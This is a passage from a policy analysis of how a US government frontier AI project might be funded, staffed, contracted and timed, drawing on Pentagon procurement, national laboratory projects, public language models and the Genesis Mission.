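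Better purchasing rules can't make Congress willing to end a program. When the Pentagon tried to cancel the E-7A in 2025, two laws barred it from spending money on the termination. The Navy did cut a troubled frigate program from 20 ships to two, but it planned to spend $2 billion finding other work for the shipyard and supporting its workforce. A national AI project with data centers in several states would probably gain similar defenders.

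### How the Pentagon buys frontier AI

The Pentagon has so far bought AI from private labs very differently from how it buys missiles. In June 2025 it signed an agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million to prototype uses of frontier AI for combat and office work. The next month it made awards with the same ceiling to Anthropic, Google and xAI.

OpenAI's agreement was for a fixed amount and used the same flexible legal form the Army had used for its goggles. This form lets officials quickly negotiate terms with companies that don't want to keep their accounts the way cost-plus contracts require. The $200 million was an upper limit, and the Pentagon committed only about $2 million when it signed.

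The four ceilings total $800 million, a small sum for both sides. It is less than a tenth of what Boeing has lost on the KC-46, and a leading lab spends far more on computing in a year. The Pentagon could pay so little because investors and other customers had already paid for the models.

Delivery was also quick. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened a website, GenAI.mil, where its roughly three million staff could use Google's Gemini, and later added models from other labs. Having several suppliers proved useful within months, because the Pentagon could turn to the other labs when it clashed with Anthropic in early 2026 over how the military could use Anthropic's models.

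But current prices may be a poor guide to future ones. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1 for a year. They presumably hoped agencies would come to depend on the products and pay more later, which is roughly what Boeing hoped when it underbid for the tanker. The government is better protected this time as long as it can switch between labs.

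The Pentagon pays to adapt models whose training the labs have already planned and funded, so it has never had to write the specification for a frontier model or pay for a failed training run. For a state that wants to use frontier AI, this is faster and cheaper than a weapons program, but it gives officials much less control over what the labs build next.

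## How have national laboratories and government AI programs performed?

The Pentagon buys frontier AI from companies, but the US government also owns institutions that could try to build it. The Energy Department has 17 national laboratories, and contractors operate all but one of them.

The government owns the land, the buildings and most of the equipment at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, but the scientists work for UT-Battelle, a partnership between the University of Tennessee and Battelle, a nonprofit research company. The government covers UT-Battelle's costs and pays it a fee that depends on a yearly rating. The fee is often around 1% of the budget at a science laboratory like this one, though operators of the weapons laboratories have earned more.

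Because the scientists aren't federal employees, civil service rules on pay and hiring don't apply to them. Most civil servants can't earn more than about $200,000 a year, even if their skills are scarce. A laboratory can hire a star researcher in weeks and pay them more than that, although the department reviews its pay scales. Directors can also spend up to about 6% of the budget on ideas from their own staff.

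AI researchers can earn far more at private labs than in government. Glenn Lockwood, an engineer who has worked on both government supercomputers and AI infrastructure, considers hiring the biggest obstacle to a public AI effort. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, he argues that higher pay wouldn't be enough, because these researchers also want a clear mission and a workplace that supports high performers.

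Under the formula for splitting cost overruns, a laboratory's operator pays close to nothing, as Boeing does for its Moon rocket. But the operator can lose the whole contract, and much of its reputation with it. In 2014 a drum of nuclear waste packed at Los Alamos burst in an underground repository. The Department of Energy paid the laboratory's operator only about $6 million of a possible $63 million in fees that year and later declined to extend its contract. A new operator took over in 2018.

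### Five large projects

The laboratories' record on large projects varies widely, even though the same department paid for all of them. These five show the range.

| Project | Plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a fusion laser | about $2.1 billion, ready around 2002 | about $3.5 billion, ready in 2009 |
| Spallation Neutron Source, a particle accelerator | $1.4 billion, 2006 | $1.4 billion, 2006 |
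| Frontier supercomputer | $600 million, 2021 | $600 million, installed in 2021, full speed in 2022 |
| Aurora supercomputer | $200 million, 2018 | $500 million for a larger machine, open to researchers in 2025 |
| Mixed-oxide fuel plant | $4.8 billion, 2016 | canceled in 2018, when the estimate was $17.2 billion and 2048 |

The National Ignition Facility, at Lawrence Livermore in California, fires 192 laser beams at a fuel capsule the size of a peppercorn. In June 1999 the energy secretary, Bill Richardson, said publicly that it was on schedule and within budget. A few months later he learned that it was late and over budget, and that managers at Livermore had known of the problems. GAO blamed poor management at the laboratory and weak oversight by the Energy Department. Livermore had underestimated how hard it would be to assemble thousands of large optical parts without letting in dust,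 and no company had ever made laser glass in such quantities.

The National Ignition Facility took more than ten years after its completion to reach ignition, the point at which fusion releases more energy than the laser delivers. Simulations had predicted ignition by 2012, but the first campaign ended that year with results far below the prediction. Scientists kept changing the capsules and laser pulses for another decade, and in December 2022 the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules and fusion released 3.15. Few private investors would have waited that long, so this is a point in favor of public laboratories when the work can wait.

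Oak Ridge had an easier job with Frontier, the first supercomputer to officially reach a billion billion calculations per second. It bought the machine from Hewlett Packard Enterprise, with processors from AMD, which competes with Nvidia and Intel for commercial customers. The laboratories usually buy such machines at fixed prices and pay when the supplier meets milestones. So even when the government reimburses a laboratory's own costs, the laboratory can buy its most expensive equipment on commercial terms.

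Argonne, near Chicago, bought its Aurora supercomputer on similar fixed-price terms and waited seven years longer than planned for it. Intel, the main supplier, canceled the processor it had promised for 2018. It then offered a much more powerful machine for 2021, but had trouble making the new chips. Intel took a $300 million charge in its federal business in 2021, which observers linked to Aurora. The fixed price seems to have protected taxpayers, but it didn't prevent the delay.

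Lockwood attributes delays in this field to laboratories deliberately betting on technology nobody has built before. The department hedged those bets by requiring Frontier and Aurora to use different designs, so the country still had Frontier when Intel struggled with Aurora. In 2017 it also gave six competing companies $258 million for early research, on condition that they paid at least 40% of the total cost themselves.

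A separate company, rather than a national laboratory, was building the mixed-oxide plant at Savannah River in South Carolina under a cost-reimbursement contract. The plant was meant to turn 34 tons of plutonium from surplus weapons into reactor fuel. According to GAO, the Department of Energy approved the $4.8 billion budget before the designers had finished some critical systems. Qualified suppliers were scarce and expensive because American companies had built almost no nuclear plants for decades. The department had spent more than $5 billion by the time it abandoned the project.

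Buying the key component from a competitive industry therefore seems to help a good deal, but it isn't enough if the supplier is attempting something it has never done, as Intel was with Aurora. It also isn't essential, since six laboratories designed and built the Spallation Neutron Source, including parts that no company sold, and finished it on budget. They had built accelerators before, and the project had a settled design.

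Building the data center for a state-run AI project would be more like building the Frontier supercomputer. The state would buy chips that companies already sell in huge numbers, although Nvidia's dominance might keep it from getting a low price. Training the model would be more like the search for fusion ignition, because a laboratory could open its data center on time and still spend years finding out why its models were worse than expected.

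### Two AI programs of the 1980s

In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build a new kind of computer that could reason from stored knowledge, understand speech and translate languages. The government created an institute in Tokyo and staffed it with researchers on loan from companies such as Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC. It spent a little over ¥50 billion (about $400 million).

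The institute based its work on logic programming, in which a computer draws conclusions from stated facts and rules. It built machines with hundreds of processors designed to run such programs. The largest ran at roughly 100 million logical steps per second, the low end of the original target of 100 million to 1 billion. But ordinary workstations had improved so quickly that few people wanted special hardware, and the machines couldn't hold a conversation or translate well. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone, because the Japanese companies showed little interest in selling it.

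The United States began the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, partly out of fear of Japan. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $1 billion on it over ten years and paid universities and companies to do all the work. It aimed to combine advances in chips, parallel computers and AI software in three military products: a driverless vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help manage naval battles.

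Martin Marietta's driverless vehicle followed a road for about one kilometer in 1985, at roughly walking pace. Shadows and changing light caused errors in its vision system. DARPA ended work on the vehicle in the late 1980s, after a new manager had cut AI funding heavily, and the initiative never came close to general machine intelligence.

DARPA's program left more behind than the Japanese project. It supported early parallel computers, speech recognition and a self-driving van at Carnegie Mellon University. By the end of the decade, the van was steering with a small neural network. A planning tool that grew out of DARPA's AI research helped the Army move equipment for the 1991 Gulf War, and the agency's director said the tool had repaid thirty years of AI funding. This is the agency's own valuation, so it deserves some skepticism.

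Both programs failed mainly because the method they had chosen didn't work well enough, a problem that wouldn't have appeared in a cost report. They spent roughly what governments chose to give them, and the Fifth Generation project ended on schedule. DARPA recovered better because it funded many groups with different ideas and could drop the ones that disappointed it.

Private investors made the same mistake. Companies that sold expert systems, which are programs built from hand-written rules, lost most of their market in the late 1980s, and Symbolics, which made specialized AI computers, went bankrupt in 1993. The government programs show that a state can keep paying for an AI method after customers have stopped wanting it, but given these private failures, they don't show that governments are worse than companies at choosing methods.

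DARPA later made faster progress on driverless vehicles by paying for results. In 2004 it offered $1 million to any team whose vehicle could finish a desert course, and the best one got a little over seven miles. The next year it doubled the prize, and five vehicles finished a course of 132 miles. Nearly 20 years of improvements in sensors and computers explain part of this progress, but the prize also attracted teams that probably would not have applied for a defense contract.

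### Language models built with public money

Governments have funded several large language models since 2022, and these allow a closer comparison with private labs. The computation needed to train a model is roughly

compute = 6 × (number of weights used for each token) × (number of tokens in the training text)

where a token is a word or part of one. BLOOM, a French-backed model, had 176 billion weights and trained on 366 billion tokens, so it needed about 3.9 × 10²³ operations. The table applies the same formula to all but GPT-4, for which it uses an outside estimate. The scores are for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that most developers reported in those years. Developers ran the exam in slightly different ways, so differences of a few points mean little.

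| Model | Funding | Released | Compute (10²³ operations) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | private | 2020 | 3.2 | 44% |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | private | March 2022 | 5.9 | 68% |
| BLOOM | public | July 2022 | 3.9 | 39% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | private | March 2023 | about 210 | 86% |
| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | private | July 2023 | 8.4 | 69% |
| Falcon 180B | public | September 2023 | 38 | about 70% |
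| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | private | December 2024 | 33 | about 88% |
| Apertus 70B | public | September 2025 | 63 | about 70% |

More than 1,000 researchers worked on BLOOM, mostly as volunteers. The company Hugging Face coordinated the work, and the French state gave computer time worth about €3 million. BLOOM used slightly more compute than GPT-3 had two years earlier, yet it did worse on this exam. One reason is that the team wanted the model to serve many languages, so only about 30% of the training text was in English, the language of the exam.

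Bad timing also hurt BLOOM. Training began on March 11, 2022. Less than three weeks later, DeepMind published its Chinchilla paper, which showed that a smaller model trained on more text would perform much better for the same computing power. A private lab could have restarted with the better approach, but BLOOM's team had a grant for one large run on a public supercomputer, so it carried on.

The Technology Innovation Institute, a research center funded by the government of Abu Dhabi, had much more money. It rented up to 4,096 Nvidia chips from Amazon to train Falcon 180B, then the largest model whose weights anyone could download. Falcon slightly beat Meta's Llama 2, the best-known open model at the time, but needed more than four times the compute. It was well behind GPT-4, which had come out six months earlier. The institute's main releases over the next two years were much smaller models.

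Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing center built Apertus, a language model covering more than 1,000 languages, on a public machine called Alps. Its developers published the training data and methods as well as the weights. They excluded text from websites whose owners had objected to AI training, even text that predated the objection. On basic tests of language and common sense, Apertus roughly matched a Llama model that Meta had trained with similar compute and released a year earlier. It was much weaker at mathematics and programming.

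Budget probably explains most of the gap between these models and the frontier. By outside estimates, xAI's Grok 4, released two months before Apertus, used roughly 80 times as much compute, which no Swiss university could have afforded.

But DeepSeek, a private Chinese lab, trained a much stronger model nine months earlier with about half of Apertus's compute, so budget doesn't explain everything. Some of that gap comes from the Swiss team's choices about languages and data, which a government racing for the frontier wouldn't have to copy. Much of the rest probably comes from skill and practice. DeepSeek had learned from building several earlier models, and it used a design in which only a small part of the network processes each token. The formula also covers only the final training run, so it leaves out whatever compute DeepSeek used for experiments beforehand.

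A state could fix the shortage of compute with money, but it would have more trouble getting the experience that comes from training one model after another, unless it hired or took over a team that already had it.

### The Genesis Mission's budget

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The Energy Department leads the mission, which aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade. The order compared it to the Manhattan Project, but the mission started without new money of its own.

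The Energy Department announced the first $320 million for the Genesis Mission in December 2025, to fund a shared science cloud and new AI models, according to FedScoop's *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals*. Lockwood found that the package included $79 million for an existing scientific computing program and $16 million for a fusion experiment, some of which predated the mission. He believes that the next $293 million, announced in March 2026, came from other offices' research budgets and that those offices then had to compete to get it back.

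*Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, broadly supports the claim that most of the money came from regular appropriations. According to the same analysis, a 2025 law also provided $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for the nuclear weapons agency. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Zhang (2026) writes that Darío Gil, the department official who runs the mission, disputes reports that he is diverting research funds to it.

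For fiscal year 2027, the White House asked for $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office to support the Genesis Mission. Both chambers of Congress rejected the request (Wilkinson, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, November 23, 2026). A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work. "We are limited by funding," Gil told Wilkinson. In early December the laboratories were still funded at the previous year's levels, under a stopgap law that expires on December 11.

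In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). The commitments come from many agencies, and it isn't clear how much of the money is new. Even $5 billion would be small next to the $100 billion or more that IFP says industry has invested in new data centers.

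Congress might find the mission easier to support if it had fewer goals. IFP noted that the Manhattan Project had one goal while Genesis had 26, and urged the Department of Energy to pick a handful. The list instead grew to 33 by November, according to the department's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). It may keep growing because, as IFP had warned, cutting it would upset the laboratories whose projects lost out and the members of Congress from their states.

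### Its deadlines and machines

The executive order gave the department 270 days to show that its computing platform worked on at least one scientific challenge, according to GovWin's *Genesis Mission Launched to Address Scientific Challenges*. That made the deadline August 21, 2026. The department presented the platform a month early, at a conference in Washington on July 22, after what FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) called "several delays and false starts". The presentation was a recorded video, which is weak evidence that the platform works, so whether the department met the deadline is debatable.

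Letting people from different institutions log in with a single account was one of the harder jobs. An Oak Ridge official told FedScoop that it took several months and was an administrative challenge as well as a technical one. A private lab rarely has to negotiate with 17 laboratories to give its own researchers access.

At the same event, the department announced 278 research teams and said it would choose the remaining larger teams by mid-September. It announced them on October 8, about three weeks late, bringing the total to 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). The October awards were worth $159 million, according to Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026). Despite the delay, the process was quick for federal grants, especially since the March call had drawn more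 than 5,000 submissions.

The computers are further behind.

| Machine | Laboratory | Size | First date given | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | about 10,000 AMD chips | early 2026 | running |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia chips | first half of 2026 | no sign of operation |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia chips | none | no sign of operation |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | not stated | 2028 | planned |

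According to StorageReview's *AMD’s Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer*, Lux was still under construction in July, and research projects were due to start using it in October. Roach (2026) reported in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* that it entered the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers at number 14 in November. The department celebrates having brought Lux online in less than a year, which is fast for a government supercomputer but some months later than first announced.

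Equinox has done worse. When it was announced, it was expected in the first half of 2026, according to ITPro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox*. But on November 24 the department said the mission had deployed only its first supercomputer, Lux. An undated Argonne National Laboratory page describes both Equinox and Solstice as "in the planning stages".

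Solstice is the only one of these machines that might be large enough for a serious frontier training run, but less is known about it than about the others. Lockwood couldn't work out who was paying for it. Argonne, Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle are developing it as a public-private partnership, so Nvidia or Oracle may bear some of the cost and want some of the computing time in return. By the time it opens, private labs will probably have moved on to newer chips.

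Los Alamos plans two more machines, Mission and Vision, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build with Nvidia chips, according to NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. Mission is for classified weapons work, and Vision is for unclassified research. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said in GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government Industry Partnership Model* that the government is "not going to design the new biggest machines" or build them.

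### What the companies supply

Companies provide the hardware and most of the AI in the Genesis Mission. The department signed its first collaboration agreements with 24 organizations in December 2025, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. Researchers can use private labs' frontier models through the platform without buying access separately for each project. Reflection AI, an American developer of open-weight models, is also to supply models to the national laboratories, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026).

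By November 2026, companies had promised computing time, model access and other help worth $2.5 billion. That is about four times the $613 million in the department's first two funding announcements, although companies presumably value their contributions at list prices. Microsoft's share is $60 million, including $40 million in cloud and AI credits that researchers can use over three years.

Genesis-Science-1, announced in July 2026, is the closest the mission comes to building a large general model. It will have around a trillion weights, which anyone will be able to download. Arcee, a small American company, found the computing power and is training the model. The department's scientists choose the problems, supply data and test the results, according to Arcee's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026). Arcee promised to release the model before the end of 2026. In August, the Department of Energy (2026)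 invited outside groups to contribute data and help adapt the model to particular fields.

This makes sensible use of the laboratories' unusual data and their staff's ability to tell whether a scientific answer is right. But the mission provides little evidence about whether a laboratory could train a frontier model, because the department hasn't asked one to try.

As with the $1 chatbots for federal agencies, the low price may not last. Companies contribute because they hope for revenue later, according to *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026). If that revenue doesn't come, or if investors become less patient with the AI industry, the department may have to pay full price for models and computing time. Congress has so far declined to raise the department's budget to the level the White House wanted.

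## How fast would a government frontier AI project be?

A government project that took over the leading private labs could have more computing power than any competitor on its first day, but one that started from nothing would probably spend years catching up, as delays to the Genesis Mission's computers suggest. Aschenbrenner and others who want a national project mostly envision merging existing labs. The speed of such a project would depend largely on whether the extra computing power outweighed the time lost in organizing the merger.

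### Chips and power

The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the chips, data centers and money behind AI. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) assume that the US government combines private companies' computing resources and spends 0.8% of national output a year on the project. NASA received that share at the peak of Apollo, and it equaled about $244 billion in 2025. Berg and Ho conclude that the project could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4.

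They count 27 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip, which can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. If the chips run for 100 days (8.6 million seconds) at 40% of full speed, the total is

27 million × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 8.6 million × 0.4 ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁹

Berg and Ho's own two methods, which start from the budget and from Nvidia's sales, give 1.2 × 10²⁹ and 3 × 10²⁹.

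The chips are arriving sooner than expected. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, so its share would be about 14 million. World capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that pace, the United States should have 27 million installed by around the end of 2026, a year early.

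But the labs don't have most of these chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the five leading American developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. Other companies use much of the rest, for example to choose which posts and advertisements people see. If the five labs' computing power grows by a factor of 2.6 to 4 each year, a project that merged them would reach 27 million H100-equivalents between early and mid-2027.

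It would then have to put all of those chips into a single run for 100 days. In 2025, OpenAI used only about half of its computing power for research and training, and the rest to serve customers. In 2024, most of its research computing went to experiments instead of final training runs. A project that stopped serving customers and running experiments for three months would lose revenue and learn very little, so 2 × 10²⁹ is better read as an upper limit than as a plan.

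Power is the weaker part of the estimate. Berg and Ho estimate that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, and assume that it would get all of this power at one site. The largest AI data center operating in November 2026, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, had about 1 gigawatt, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The largest planned one, a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3 gigawatts in 2028.

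Even 7.4 gigawatts looks too low. Epoch AI expects Meta's planned Hyperion site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, running on roughly 1.6 gigawatts. At that ratio, 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 12 gigawatts.

Berg and Ho chose a single site, however, because it is the hardest case. Google has already trained models across several data centers. The five largest planned sites will have about 9 gigawatts in total once finished, mostly in 2028, and they serve several competing labs. A government could arrange to join them for one training run, but the companies probably wouldn't. Power stations of more than 3 gigawatts have typically taken about five years to build, but Berg and Ho think the government could use the Defense Production Act to have its orders filled first or take power from nearby plants.

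Money would make less difference than it did for Apollo. Companies' spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or about 3% of US output, according to Epoch AI. That is roughly four times the Apollo-sized budget of $244 billion a year that Berg and Ho imagine. A government that spent that much would be adding to the private spending and bidding for the same chips. A single company in Taiwan makes almost all of them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), so some of the new money would probably just raise prices.

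Most of the gain would therefore have to come from merging what already exists. Berg and Ho estimate that the whole project would be about two years ahead of the trend, with roughly one of those years coming from merging alone. They also warn that researchers need time for the smaller experiments that make a very large run safe to attempt, and more chips don't shorten that time much.

### How much delay would cancel the gain?

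Suppose that N equal labs merge, and that the merged project then makes no progress for T years while managers argue about buildings, contracts and who is in charge. Merging multiplies the computing power of one lab by N, once. If the labs had stayed separate, each would have multiplied its own computing power by 2.5 every year, which is how fast the chips sold each quarter have grown since 2024, according to Bogaart and colleagues. The two paths are level when

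N = 2.5^T, or T = ln N / ln 2.5

For four labs, T is about 1.5 years. If the merger wastes six months, the project is a year ahead of where a single lab would have been. If the merger wastes two years, the project is six months behind and stays behind unless it grows faster than the labs would have.

Real labs don't have equal computing power, and the leading ones have grown faster than the industry. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, which are about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI.

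| Labs that merge | Computing power compared with the largest lab | Break-even delay at 2.5-fold growth | Break-even delay at fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four equal labs | 4 times | 1.5 years | 1.0 year |
| All five real labs | 3.5 times | 1.4 years | 0.9 years |
| OpenAI and Anthropic only | 1.7 times | 0.6 years | 0.4 years |

Fourfold growth can't last long, because the labs achieve it partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI gives the example of two labs that start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs each year while the total triples. They would have about 80% within five years, and after that they could grow only as fast as chip production. Slower growth makes a merger more valuable. If the labs' computing power grew by only 50% a year, merging four of them would be equal to about 3.4 years of growth.

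A project that was always slightly slow would lose its lead much more gradually than one that stopped. If it doubled its computing power each year while separate labs would have multiplied theirs by 2.5, the lead from merging four labs would last about six years. It is also pessimistic to assume that a disorganized project would get no new chips, since suppliers would presumably keep filling orders that the labs had already placed.

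This leaves out research ideas, which might matter more. DeepSeek's results with modest computing power show how much a good team can gain from better methods. Merging labs could help, because separate labs keep their results secret and often have to repeat one another's failed experiments. Merged teams could share those results and use the saved computing power for new experiments.

They might also try fewer things, as Thierer's case for competition suggests. A merged project would need managers willing to fund a team that most of their colleagues thought was wrong. Groves did this for uranium, but he had only a few methods to choose from and could see quite soon how much material each produced.

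Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) adds that bureaucracy and China's response could cancel the gain. China might merge its own labs, perhaps more efficiently, or try to slow the American project by blockading Taiwan. The research group calls the piece a rough note and doesn't try to quantify these effects. It concludes that the United States might speed up or slow down, which seems right for any delay of around a year.

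### Could the government hire the people?

National laboratories can pay more than the civil service limit of about $200,000 a year, and typically advertise senior AI posts at about $150,000 to $250,000. Private labs often advertise salaries above $300,000 for experienced researchers and add stock that can be worth much more. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. Meta offered some researchers far more when it rebuilt its AI lab that year.

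A government that could afford the chips for a frontier project could easily afford to pay researchers these sums. Five hundred researchers at $2 million each would cost $1 billion a year, while OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026. The difficulty is political. The president earns $400,000, and members of Congress would have to defend paying hundreds of public employees several times as much.

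Even if Congress allowed higher pay, Lockwood's objection about the workplace would remain. He argues that government moves slowly because it works by consensus, and that ambitious people find it demoralizing to work beside colleagues who keep their salaries for life after they stop doing anything important. He also points out that training new experts wouldn't solve the problem, because private labs would hire them away.

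The best evidence against him is the AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in 2023 to test frontier models and study their dangers. It has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000, high for a British official but low for an AI researcher. Even so, it hired Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety research teams at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as its chief scientist, and Jade Leung, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, as its chief technology officer. It offered them early access to unreleased models and a job that mattered to them, in an organization that behaved more like a startup than a ministry.

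This fits what Lockwood says about mission and workplace better than it fits his pessimism. But the institute needs far fewer people than a lab that trains frontier models, and the work it offers is somewhat different. People who want to check models on the public's behalf have few other places to do it, while several companies already offer the chance to build the best model in the world, for much higher pay.

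Its American counterpart shows how quickly a government can lose this advantage. The first director of the US AI Safety Institute left in February 2025, within weeks of a new president taking office, and the administration renamed the institute and changed its purpose that June. Few researchers would give up stock in a private company for a mission that might change at the next election.

A project that took over existing labs would begin with their staff, so retention would matter more than recruitment. Company employees working under a government contract could stay outside the civil service pay limits. But their stock would be worth much less if the company could no longer sell its best models, and replacing stock awards of $1.5 million each for about 4,000 OpenAI employees would cost $6 billion a year. Some employees would leave even if their stock were replaced, because they hadn't agreed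 to work for the government. Others might not be able to stay, since US security clearances normally require citizenship and many of the labs' researchers are foreign.

### Who could change the plan, and how quickly?

The head of a private lab can stop an experiment and give its chips to another team the same day. Larger changes can also happen fast. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, a direct competitor. Anthropic also got part of the newer Colossus 2, and will pay up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI.

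A US agency starts drafting its budget about a year and a half before the money arrives. Congress often misses the deadline and passes a stopgap law instead, which usually holds spending at the previous year's level and forbids new programs. This is a minor problem for an agency whose budget grows by 3% a year, but OpenAI's computing budget roughly tripled in 2026. A government project with the same plan would have had to run at about a third of its intended spending until Congress passed a full-year budget.

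If Congress fails to pass even a stopgap, agencies run out of money and shut down. When this happened during Lockwood's time in government, he was working for a contractor, which covered his salary. He asks what would happen to a data center full of idle chips. At Anthropic's price for the Colossus sites, idle chips would cost about $41 million a day, and a 43-day shutdown like the one in late 2025 would waste nearly $1.8 billion.

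Congress can avoid most of this by providing money that doesn't expire at the end of the year. Contractor-operated laboratories have often worked through shutdowns on funds left over from earlier budgets. But members of Congress dislike giving up their yearly control, and to move a large sum from one purpose to another, an agency usually needs the agreement of the committees that granted the money.

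Choosing a supplier takes longer too. A company that loses a federal competition can protest to GAO, which has up to 100 days to decide, and the agency normally can't begin the work until then. The loser can also sue, as Amazon did after the Pentagon chose Microsoft in October 2019 for a cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. A judge stopped the work the following February, and the Pentagon canceled the contract in July 2021 without getting the system. By the break-even calculation, a delay that long would more than cancel the benefit of merging four labs.

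This danger is greatest at the start, when the government picks its partners. The government can reduce it by hiring every serious candidate, as the Pentagon did with its four AI awards in 2025, or by using the flexible agreements that are harder to protest. Once the project is running, its speed depends more on whether the director can move money freely within one large budget or has to ask permission. A government director with a fixed list of approved projects could be stuck with an outdated method, as the BLOOM team was.

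### Do investors control spending any better?

Private labs also lose money, and investors have repeatedly given them more. This resembles the soft budgets that economists blame for waste in public bodies. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of Epoch AI.

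Customers provide some of the discipline at private labs. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and a lab whose models people stopped buying would find it much harder to raise money. A secret government project would have no customers, so officials would have to judge for themselves whether its models were worth the cost.

For a long time, the technology companies that build most of the data centers could pay for them from their own earnings, so they had little need to persuade anyone else to fund them. That is changing. Capital spending by the five largest has been growing by about 70% a year, while cash from their operations grows by about 23%, according to The Decoder. On those trends, spending would overtake cash around the third quarter of 2026. The cash Amazon had left after investment fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion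 in a year, The Next Web (2026) reported. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, and FactSet (2026) found that the five companies were turning increasingly to debt and leasing.

Companies that depend on lenders and new shareholders cannot ignore a falling market. US chip stocks lost a quarter of their value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St. Reuters reported that investors were worried about how companies would finance AI, whether it would be profitable, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction.

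The sell-off shows that private money can become more expensive within weeks, whereas Congress kept paying for the nuclear airplane for 15 years. The sell-off is poor evidence that investors can tell good AI projects from bad ones, because prices fell across the industry, partly for political reasons, after investors had financed almost everything for several years. The latest spending figures predate the worst of the fall, so it is too early to say whether any lab has cut a training run because of it.

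A long slump in private funding could give a government project an advantage in speed. Private labs might have to stop buying chips, while a government with a firm commitment from Congress could keep buying them at lower prices. Similar patience let scientists at the National Ignition Facility keep working for a decade after their first failure. It would be a disadvantage if the AI project was pursuing the wrong method and nobody could make it stop.

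### Which contract for which part of the work?

A government project could use different kinds of contracts for different parts of frontier AI, since some parts are much easier to describe in advance than others.

| Part of the work | Suitable terms | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, power and data centers | market price, with payment when the equipment works | few suppliers, so prices rise with demand |
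| Research and small experiments | repayment of costs plus a fixed fee, up to a yearly limit | no financial reason to economize |
| A large training run | repayment of costs, released in stages | pressure to continue after poor early results |
| A model with a defined ability | milestone payment | the lab trains the model to pass the test |
| Independent evaluations | fixed price for each one, or milestone payment | the evaluator does the minimum |

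Chips and data centers have market prices because companies regularly buy and rent them. The government could sign long leases with several cloud companies, which would protect it from price rises like the 30% increase that Epoch AI found in 2026. Paying these suppliers at cost would give up the main advantage of buying from a competitive industry.

Repaying costs suits research because nobody can write a useful specification for it, and because repayment avoids giving the team a financial reason to ignore warning signs. The government could release money for a large training run in stages, paying for the full run only if smaller runs had performed as the researchers predicted.

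Milestones suit abilities that an outsider can check. For example, the government might offer $500 million to each of two labs whose model could find and repair most of the flaws that testers had planted in a copy of government software. The testers would have to keep the flaws secret and change them each time, or the labs would learn to find those particular flaws. The testers should also include the people who will use the model, since the Army's goggles met their specification and still ended up in storage.

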